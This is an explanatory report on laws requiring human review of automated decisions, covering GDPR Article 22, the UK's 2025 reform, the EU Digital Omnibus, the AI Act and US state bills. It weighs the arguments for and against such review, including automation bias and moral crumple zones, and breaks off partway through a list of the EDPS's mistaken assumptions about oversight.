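# Mandatory human review of AI decisions and inventions: arguments, evidence and effects on knowledge work

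## What the law requires a human to do

A human review requirement is a legal rule that a machine's output may not take effect, or may not stand if someone challenges it, unless a person has examined it. Legislatures have written such rules for decisions about welfare benefits, jobs, credit, medical care and policing. The reviewer is the person who examines the output and can accept or change it. Replacing the output with a different one is called an override. The rules differ greatly in when the reviewer must be involved and what the reviewer must be able to do.

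Take an ordinary claim for housing benefit. A woman fills in a form online. A model compares her answers with tax and bank records and scores the claim for likely ineligibility, and the agency's software refuses every claim above a threshold. She gets a letter. A legislature that wants a person involved can place one at any of four points:

- before the decision, so that an official must read the file before the refusal goes out
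- on request afterwards, so that an official looks again only if she asks
- on appeal, so that an appeals officer or tribunal hears her case if she formally contests the refusal
- over the system as a whole, so that nobody need look at her claim in particular, but an official watches how the model behaves and can correct it or switch it off.

The usual terms cover only two of these. A person is "in the loop" if they must act before each decision takes effect, and "on the loop" if they watch and can step in. Review on request and review on appeal fit neither term. In both, the machine's refusal stands until the claimant challenges it, so review protects only people who know they can complain and do so.

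European and British data protection law regulates solely automated decisions, which are those made with no meaningful human involvement. Much of the law therefore depends on what counts as meaningful. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome. If an official confirms two hundred refusals of claims an hour without opening a file, those refusals are still solely automated, even though a person approved each one.

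### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 and was the basis of an €825 million fine on Uber. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or "similarly significant" effects on someone. Refusing a social benefit is a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

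Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Solely automated decisions can use health data, ethnicity and other "special category" data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

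The article requires human involvement at two of the four points. By default, a person must be involved before the decision is made, but where an exception applies, a person must be involved only on request.

The housing claimant has a weaker right to human intervention than someone refused a loan by a bank's model, which is an odd result for a rule about fundamental rights. The article expressly grants that right only when the decision rests on a contract or consent, and a benefits agency will normally rely on a statute. For decisions that a statute authorises, the article requires "suitable measures" to protect the person and leaves the legislature to choose them. The preamble suggests that these should include human intervention, but it does not bind in the way an article does.

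Two interpretations have made Article 22 stricter than its wording alone. In its 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. It also read the article as a prohibition that binds organisations from the start. Under the competing interpretation, the article gives people a right that has no effect until they invoke it.

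The EU's Court of Justice then widened the article's reach in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. Companies can therefore no longer avoid the rule by having one company run the model and another supply an employee to pass on the result.

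Rijo traces legal limits on automated decisions to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing and also restricted administrative and private decisions. An EU directive of 24 October 1995 turned these limits into a general right, which the GDPR kept, with explicit references to profiling.

### Britain's reversal of the default

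The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by solely automated means without qualifying for one of three exceptions, as long as they provide safeguards.

Article 22A defines the terms and puts the phrase "meaningful human involvement" in the statute, whereas the EU has it only in guidance. Article 22B keeps a restriction similar to the old one for decisions that use special category data. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

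Under the change, a human reviews the housing claimant's case after the letter is sent instead of before. If she had claimed a disability benefit, the model would have needed her health data, and the stricter Article 22B would have applied. So two people dealing with the same agency can have different rights to human review, depending on what data their claims involve.

### The dispute over loosening Article 22

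In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut the cost of complying with EU digital law. Article 22 currently gives people a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions unless one of three exceptions applies. The Commission's version would allow such decisions "only where" one of the same three conditions holds. It would also add that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

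Critics objected to both parts. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, complained in its position paper (EDRi, 2026) that the proposal turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also saw the proposal as a retreat from a general ban.

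The new sentence structure permits the same decisions as the old one, because "not unless A, B or C" and "only if A, B or C" are logically equivalent. It does change how judges and regulators approach a doubtful case, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

The wording on necessity matters more. A bank that uses a model to decide loan applications could have a loan officer decide them instead. If "necessary" means that no less intrusive method would work, the model fails the test, and the bank must get explicit consent or involve a person in the decision. The Working Party took roughly this view, and its example of real necessity was an employer facing tens of thousands of applications for one job. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that a loan officer could decide would no longer count against the bank. Most consumer lending, insurance and hiring involves a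 contract or the prospect of one, so the contract exception could grow to cover a large part of what the article now restricts. The change would not affect the benefit claimant, because her agency relies on a statute.

In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) defends the change as the Commission's most useful clarification of the article. He worries that data protection authorities read the GDPR so broadly that legislators have to settle such questions in binding text. His worry has some merit, since an exception hardly exists if nearly every employer and lender fails its necessity test. But the Commission's remedy goes far in the other direction, because it does not indicate what would still make an automated decision unnecessary.

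The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed position more than once. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the Council of the EU's draft of 20 February 2026, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), deleted the amendment and left Article 22 as it was. Barczentewicz reports that the draft of 21 May restored a rewrite of the article, but with the old "right not to be subject" wording and without the Commission's sentence on necessity, which had moved to the preamble. Under Recital 38 of the text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in June, the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from making it by solely automated means. The recital also provides that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

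The draft mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would replace all of Article 22 but keep the three exceptions and the right to human intervention where an organisation relies on contract or consent. Together, the June texts formally keep the prohibition but put much of the loosening in the preamble, to which judges may, but need not, give weight. Barczentewicz also objects that the Council gives the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, the task of specifying criteria for Article 22 decisions. This objection seems overstated, since the GDPR already gives the Board that task and the draft mostly updates a cross-reference.

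The Council agreed its final negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections that Rudl reports concerned cookie rules. Press coverage of the mandate focused on parts of the package other than Article 22. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention the article. This omission would be expected if the member states had largely settled Article 22 by June, but it does not prove that the June wording remained unchanged after four more months of negotiation.

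Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties text. The draft could still change a great deal before a vote, and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position only in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council and Commission start after that. On that timetable, the EU would miss the target its heads of government set in March 2026, when they called for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year. Until the institutions agree, the 2018 text of Article 22 still applies, along with the SCHUFA judgment and the 2017 guidelines.

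### The AI Act and the person who watches

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

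Article 14 does not require anyone to read the housing claim. The Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use of AI, so an official must be able to monitor the model and intervene, but the agency can comply even if no one reads most refusals before they are sent. Any limited right the claimant has to human review still comes from Article 22 of the GDPR or from the statute that governs her benefit.

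The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by, say, comparing faces on a station camera with a database. Nobody using such a system may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the most demanding in-the-loop rule in the Act. But EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses, where a false match does the most damage, if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

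These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the AI Act half of the Digital Omnibus, which moved much faster than the data protection half, postponed them. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the new deadlines have been in force since July. According to Barczentewicz, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

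### American state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. Instead, state legislatures have been writing human review requirements sector by sector, mostly for healthcare, education, public services, journalism, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys these bills and finds that their wording varies. Some forbid "solely relying" on AI, some make a human the "final" decision-maker, and others call for "oversight", "review", "meaningful review" or "intervention". Khan sorts them into four types, roughly from least to most demanding.

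| Type of bill | What it demands | Enacted examples in Khan's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | A person takes some part in the decision or reviews it | Virginia HB 1642 and Kentucky SB 4, both 2025 |
| Worker-in-command | The worker can reject, modify or override the output | No clear example |
| Enhanced weight for the worker's evaluation | The reviewer gathers evidence independently of the machine | No clear example |
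| Protected functions | A machine may not perform the task or make the decision | Texas SB 815, 2025 |

The simplest type of law can require very little. Virginia's bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without human involvement, which could mean anything from a full rehearing to a glance. Kentucky's law, which applies to the public sector, makes review depend on the level of risk or the kind of use. Khan also describes weaker bills under which a company need only report whether a person took part. Under others, any human review of a healthcare document frees the business from having to disclose that it used AI, so the business can benefit from a hurried review even if it catches no errors.

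Worker-in-command bills would give workers more power over how AI is used in their workplace. The proposed federal Right to Override Act would let healthcare workers set aside the output of a clinical decision system when, in their professional judgement, this serves the patient. California's SB 1011 would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version would also have barred companies from using performance metrics that push workers to accept the model's recommendations. That deleted clause addressed a weakness of override rights, since a nurse can't freely use the right if her manager counts overrides against her. Another California bill, AB 2575, would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

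Bills of the third type are meant to prevent rubber-stamping by giving the reviewer a separate task. California's SB 947 would make the reviewer of an employment decision compile independent evidence about the worker. Washington's SB 5956 would forbid schools from disciplining a student based on an algorithmic prediction without an independent human investigation. The reviewer would have to produce something that an inspector could later ask to see, which a duty simply to "review" does not guarantee.

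The last type bars AI from the decision altogether. Texas, according to Khan, prohibits the use of algorithms in denying healthcare benefits. An Illinois nursing bill lists tasks that AI may not perform, including triage, nursing assessments and discharge decisions. Washington State, unlike Texas, allows algorithms in benefit decisions, but a law passed in 2026 requires a physician to review any denial an algorithm proposes. A model may still approve treatment by itself, so physicians spend their review time on cases in which a patient could lose a benefit.

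Khan writes from labour's perspective and ranks the bills by how much authority they give workers. The people affected by the decisions might rank them differently. A nurse's right to override the software helps a patient only if the nurse uses that right well, and AB 2575's shield against liability helps the patient, if at all, only by making the nurse less afraid to disagree with the software.

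California's privacy agency finalised cross-sector rules on automated decision-making technology on 24 July 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. To count as human involvement under the rules, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet that standard falls outside the rules on automated decisions, so the definition limits their scope much as "solely" does in Article 22.

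### Patent law

Patent law also requires a human, but to conceive the invention rather than to review a machine's output. In the United States, the inventor must be a natural person who conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A patent examiner reviews every application, but does so to check whether the invention is new and meets the other legal conditions, whether or not a computer was involved. If a model proposes a new compound and a chemist checks the structure and approves it, that approval might fully satisfy a human review requirement, but it would not by itself make the chemist the inventor.

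## The case for requiring a human

Supporters of human review requirements want different things from the reviewer, which partly explains why the laws differ so much. Some want the reviewer to catch mistakes. Others want someone who will listen to the claimant, someone to hold responsible, a slower system or a saved job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a person in the loop can play:

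- corrective: fixing the machine's errors, fitting its output to unusual circumstances or countering its bias
- resilience: taking over, or stopping the system, when it breaks down
- justificatory: giving reasons for the decision
- dignitary: protecting the dignity of the person whom the decision affects
- accountability: bearing legal or moral responsibility
- stand-in: serving as evidence that somebody has done something about the risks of automation
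- friction: slowing the system down
- "warm body": keeping a human job in existence
- interface: helping people to use the system.

These roles require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions must know how the system produced them but need not be able to change them, and one who is there only to take the blame needs no power.

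The reasons for requiring a human can also call for different people. In the housing benefit office, a data analyst may be best placed to notice that the model misreads a whole class of tenancy, a caseworker to listen to the claimant, and a senior manager to answer to a tribunal for buying the system. A statute that requires only "human review" leaves the agency to decide which of them to hire.

### Errors that a person can see

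The premises of the argument from error are that some cases depend on facts the model never received, and that a person who looks at the case can notice those facts or ask about them. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is wrong for her, and a physician who knows she refuses them can adjust it.

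Their main real-world example is MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people and sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they didn't check. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

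The comparison favours review, but it was not an experiment, and the cases staff handled may have differed from those the software handled alone. Reviewers also still got 44% of fraud accusations wrong, which is poor protection.

The law professor Aziz Huq is the best-known critic of the argument. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check mistakenly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the story troubling, but thinks it misleads people about policy because it includes only the error that review removed, and reviewers also introduce errors.

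Whether review helps overall depends on the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of right outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes. If a model decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer with a detection rate of 50% fixes 25 of them. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the 950 right outputs, she adds 28 or 29 new errors, and the agency ends up with more errors than if it had used the model alone. A small false override rate does more damage when the model is more accurate.

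Huq objects to reviewing only the refusals that claimants appeal, because people with bad claims will appeal too. He doubts that officials can easily tell them from people with good claims, and he expects wealth, class and know-how to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim. Wrongly reversing a refusal also harms others, such as a needy applicant who would otherwise have received the benefit.

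He also objects that many benefit rules specify in advance which facts count, so a claimant may have nothing relevant to add. And if the model lacks data that matters, he argues, the agency should fix it for everyone instead of one complaint at a time.

The objection about fixed rules seems weak. A rule can settle which facts count, but the agency's record of those facts can still be wrong, as Taylor's was. The argument for fixing the model is stronger, but somebody has to discover the fault first. Huq himself allows that individual review, alongside audits, might help diagnose problems across a system. In Michigan, the audit came after the agency had begun taking people's money.

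Still, the argument from error fails if reviewers catch few errors, or if they introduce more errors than they correct. Researchers have measured both rates in experiments. The law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on a different basis because they expect machines to outperform human experts in more and more areas. In their view, the claim that people catch what machines miss "will wear thin as technology evolves".

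### Being heard by someone who can change the result

*From Stem to Stern* (2024) recounts that when an algorithm determined British students' exam grades in 2020, some students protested with signs that read "Your algorithm does not know me". This complaint is different from saying that the grade is wrong, because a student who got the grade she deserved could still object that nobody had considered her.

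The argument from dignity holds that someone who faces a serious decision is owed a chance to answer it, which requires a listener who can understand her reasons and act on them. On this view, a system that only runs her data through a model treats her as an object to sort. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this argument, in which the mere presence of a human makes the decision more humane, from a weak one, which they find more palatable. In the weak version, the human matters because of what her involvement makes possible, such as adding context or contesting the result. Kaminski and Urban (2021) develop the idea of contesting decisions in *The Right to Contest AI*, which proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern whole systems.

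Huq rejects nearly every step of the dignity argument. He distrusts the word "dignity", citing a survey that found five senses of it in US Supreme Court opinions. He also doubts that human officials treat people with more respect than machines do. An official in a busy welfare office may judge a claimant in minutes, scrutinize her failings and take a dislike to her, and an impersonal machine would spare her that treatment.

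He also does not think that American law values participation for its own sake. Criminal defendants usually take part through a lawyer, so the law mostly protects their choice of representative. The state often gives no reasons for its decisions, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A model's designers, meanwhile, put reasons into it when they choose its data and its goal. He suggests that what remains of the demand for a human may be little more than "an aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state, which their children may not share.

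Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A claimant could then challenge a badly built system, but could not complain merely because no human had looked at her case. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, supports him in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and adds that many people may come to prefer machines. He points to eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But a dispute over a purchase has little in common with losing a home, and an unhappy eBay customer can shop elsewhere.

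Some evidence suggests that people care who decides. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research in which people saw human judges as fairer than AI judges. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although how the data had been gathered mattered far more. Shany (2023) finds that advocates have in practice justified new human rights partly on the grounds of broad political support. Popularity may explain why a legislature adopts a right, but it doesn't show that the right is a good idea. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where the city gave in to pressure from residents, dropped an effective model for locating defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found far fewer.

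Other replies to Huq don't depend on what people prefer. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the common inference that machines must be an improvement because humans decide so badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This argument is strong against anyone who treats human failings as proof that a machine will do better, but weaker against Huq, who wants each system to be justified by its performance.

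Brennan-Marquez and Henderson offer a more ambitious reply, which they call role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be open to the same kind of judgement. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, which a machine can never be. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, answers that role-reversibility is only a means to further ends, which a system with AI judges might reach another way. If he is right, role-reversibility is a reason to make human judges answerable to the rules they apply, but it does not establish that judges must be human.

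Huq rejects mercy as a basis for a right to a human decision because nobody is entitled to mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that no machine could show it, even in principle. Huq's point doesn't necessarily defeat their view, since a defendant might have no right to mercy but still have a right to a judge capable of it. Their argument applies much better to sentencing than to housing benefit, where an official usually cannot award money that the statute does not allow.

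The disagreement may come down to whether one accepts the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan's argument that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if it treats them as responsible equals who take part in decisions about them. Huq admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response to this, and says only that he does not find it compelling as a general matter. Readers who accept Allan's premise will think accuracy figures are irrelevant, while those who reject it will find most of Huq's case persuasive.

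Even if the claimant is owed a hearing, current review rules may not provide one. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who operates the system and neglecting whether the person being judged can question the decision. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals illustrates the problem. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI tool is to read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee then signs or revises. The stated aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagrees with the tool, the agency investigates the discrepancy, which makes it easier to agree. Under this plan, software does most of the weighing of the claimant's testimony, although she gets a hearing and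 a human signs the ruling.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) sympathises with the aim of protecting human agency but concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. He would involve people before, after and above the loop as well as in it, by giving them ways to shape and contest automated decisions.

The dignity argument depends less on reviewers' ability to spot mistakes than the error argument does. In the strong version, detection rates are irrelevant. In the weak version, the official must be able to recognise a good objection, but this is easier than finding a mistake unaided because the claimant tells her where to look. Both versions give little support to review by an official who never listens.

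### Someone who has to answer for it

One argument for requiring a human is that a person, unlike a model, can be held accountable for a bad decision. A tribunal can ask an official why she refused a claim and criticise her answer. An official who expects such questions has a reason to take care. If no named person is responsible, the agency can blame the software, the vendor can blame the agency's data, and the claimant is left without an explanation.

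Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A doctor who uses software that only offers recommendations can meet that test. But an organisation can also appoint someone who has none of these as a "liability sponge", to take the blame for faults that designers or managers caused. Critics call a related problem the moral crumple zone. If the aim is compensation, a legislature could make the agency or the vendor liable instead of the reviewer.

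Supporters may reply that a company can pay compensation without anyone explaining what went wrong. That seems right, but the person best able to explain may be the manager who chose the system and set its thresholds, not the clerk who approved one of its outputs. So the argument supports naming a responsible person more strongly than it supports human review of every case. It still holds if reviewers miss most errors, since someone has to answer for the errors they miss. But it would be unfair to punish a reviewer for missing an error that hardly anyone would have caught.

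### Slowing the machine down

A single fault in an automated system can produce thousands of wrong decisions before anyone notices. The argument from friction is that requiring a person to act on each case limits how fast such errors can accumulate. Crootof and colleagues give the example of high-frequency trading, which a regulator could slow by requiring human approval of individual trades.

Michigan reversed 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to a news report that Crootof and colleagues cite. An official who spent half an hour on each case would have needed 22,000 hours, or about twelve years of working time. A small fraud unit would probably have received complaints from angry claimants long before it finished reviewing the cases.

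The same reasoning can apply to whole policies. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* describes Article 22 as a systemic limit on automation, meant to keep automated decisions from becoming normal in areas that affect people's life chances. On this view, the cost of review is part of its purpose, because employers and agencies that must pay reviewers have a reason to automate less.

Huq agrees that a right to a human decision would slow the state down, and that the delay might be worthwhile for armed drones. But he objects that the value of delay depends on the activity. Delay in accusing benefit claimants of fraud protects them, but they run short of rent if their payments are late. A legislature can answer much of this objection by requiring human review only of decisions that hurt people, as Washington State does for algorithmic denials of healthcare benefits.

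Friction doesn't require a person, which is a harder problem for the argument. A daily cap on refusals, or a waiting period before each one takes effect, would also contain a fault, probably for less money. Supporters could reply that an official might notice the same odd refusal recurring, but then they are relying on her to spot errors. The argument from friction alone works even if reviewers correct nothing, but only if they take their time, and an official who approves two hundred refusals an hour adds very little friction.

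### Jobs, skill and the authority to overrule

Unions and professional bodies also raise the reviewer's own interests. Khan writes that unions and labour advocates see human review provisions as a vital protection against job loss. The worry extends to workers who keep their jobs, because they can lose skill and authority, and eventually pay, as software takes over their judgement.

The case for requiring a human rests on moral arguments as well as self-interest. The law professor Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, argues that AI should complement professionals rather than replace them, because meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. He adds that although human decision-makers are expensive, their wages pay for the consumption that the economy depends on. The American Medical Association takes a similar position, using the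 term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

A rule that requires only review serves these interests badly. Someone who spends her day approving outputs may keep her salary but forget how to do the work. Khan warns that businesses can also reassure the public that a person is involved while moving that person from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they only watch. Labour therefore tends to favour stronger rules.

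Supporters of worker-in-command bills, which let workers overrule AI systems, argue that frontline workers have instincts that go beyond the data and the model's predictions. For example, Khan reports that the original version of New York's SB 8451 would have let media workers approve, deny or modify any AI-generated content used in their newsrooms.

Other bills reserve specific tasks for people. Rhode Island's S 2197, now law, bars using AI to replace therapeutic functions but lets it support the delivery of mental healthcare. Therapists therefore keep practising therapy, which protects their skill more directly than a right to override AI would. Khan mentions campaigns that go further and try to stop employers from replacing whole occupations with AI, including teachers, court reporters and college faculty.

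Unions also negotiate such terms directly with employers. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios provides that an AI system is not a writer and that a studio may not require a writer to use one. Khan sees union contracts as templates for legislation because negotiators can fit them to how people and machines interact in a particular workplace. But such contracts cover only workers whose union is strong enough to win them.

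The main objection to these rules is that they put workers ahead of the people the decisions affect. Crootof and colleagues write that saving doctors' jobs may be great, but not if those doctors injure more patients. They also think that professionals often present job protection as error correction. The distinction matters because a legislature worried about error could instead require more accurate software, even if that eliminates jobs.

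Labour's best reply is that the two sets of interests often coincide. A nurse who can safely overrule a bad recommendation protects both her patient and her own standing, and Khan notes that consumer groups are among the supporters of many of these bills. But the patient gains only if the nurse overrules the software well, so this reply depends on the argument from error. A union could instead defend jobs as a public good in their own right. That defence would hold even if reviewers caught no errors, provided the rules do keep people in work, which is a separate empirical question. The rules could then also be compared with other ways of supporting workers, such as retraining or wage insurance.

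Labour's demands can also conflict with the argument from accountability. The liability shield in California's AB 2575 would be fair to a nurse who had no real chance of catching the fault, but an injured patient would have to seek redress from the hospital or the software company rather than from the nurse.

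## The cases against requiring a human

Some critics of human review requirements think reviewers make people trust algorithms that government agencies should never have bought. Others think reviewers interfere with algorithms that make better decisions than the reviewers do. Both groups draw on research into how badly people supervise software, but the first would make it harder for governments to adopt algorithms, while the second would sometimes make adoption compulsory.

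### Review as false assurance

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. His argument against all of them has three steps:

1. People cannot reliably do the oversight that these policies ask of them.
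2. Policymakers assume that they can, so the promise of a human overseer helps agencies to adopt flawed algorithms.
3. When an algorithm does harm, the agency's leaders and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

On the first step, he argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions miss many of the most controversial cases, because judges and child welfare workers already make the final decision. An agency that fully automates its decisions can avoid the restrictions by adding a token human reviewer.

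Officials with real discretion sometimes trust a tool too much and sometimes too little. London police judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode a tool's advice to release defendants before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Policies that require "meaningful" input usually expect the reviewer to have authority to override the algorithm, to understand how it works and to weigh all the relevant information herself. Judges already have that authority. Green cites studies in which explanations meant to help people understand an algorithm made them trust its wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

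He takes an explanation from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An agency usually buys a model because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find the model's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

Despite this evidence, review can sometimes work. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. But his second step requires only that policymakers expect more from reviewers than reviewers deliver.

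Green's main example of that step is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew the tool had flaws, so it required a written list of warnings and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does, the worries about accuracy and due process remain. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough for judges to see at all.

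The dilemma is a problem for the court's reason for upholding that particular sentence. It seems less of a problem for the general rule that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it, since a witness's evidence can also change a verdict without determining it.

For the third step, he describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, Austria's public employment service praises the precision of the algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics object.

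Green thinks some tools, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even if they were accurate and their reviewers made no mistakes. Good review would only make such tools harder to oppose, in his view. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in public before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it. He doesn't want them to remove the reviewer and let the algorithm run alone.

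### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored trouble with a clogged pipe for weeks.

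Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew in control. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring Airbus systems rather than flying by hand, and they failed to recover from a stall. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

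Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. Elish expects operators to become "crumple zones", who take the blame for a system's failure, mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

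That limits how far her cases apply to a benefits office, where a wrongful refusal rarely makes the news. She also studied public blame rather than legal liability, but *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns that British and EU legal rules can lead to "scapegoating" of reviewers for failures outside their control. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability to the people outside the loop who make the choices behind an AI product. That would leave the review requirement intact, so the crumple zone is a better argument for changing who is liable than for removing the reviewer.

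### Twelve mistaken assumptions and a misleading metaphor

Some of the scepticism comes from inside the European institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU bodies handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published in September of that year, lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong or too optimistic:

- about the machine: that it will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person
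- about people and machines together: that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, that the reviewer has the authority to decide, that a person and a machine work better together, that the reviewer has the means to override, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system
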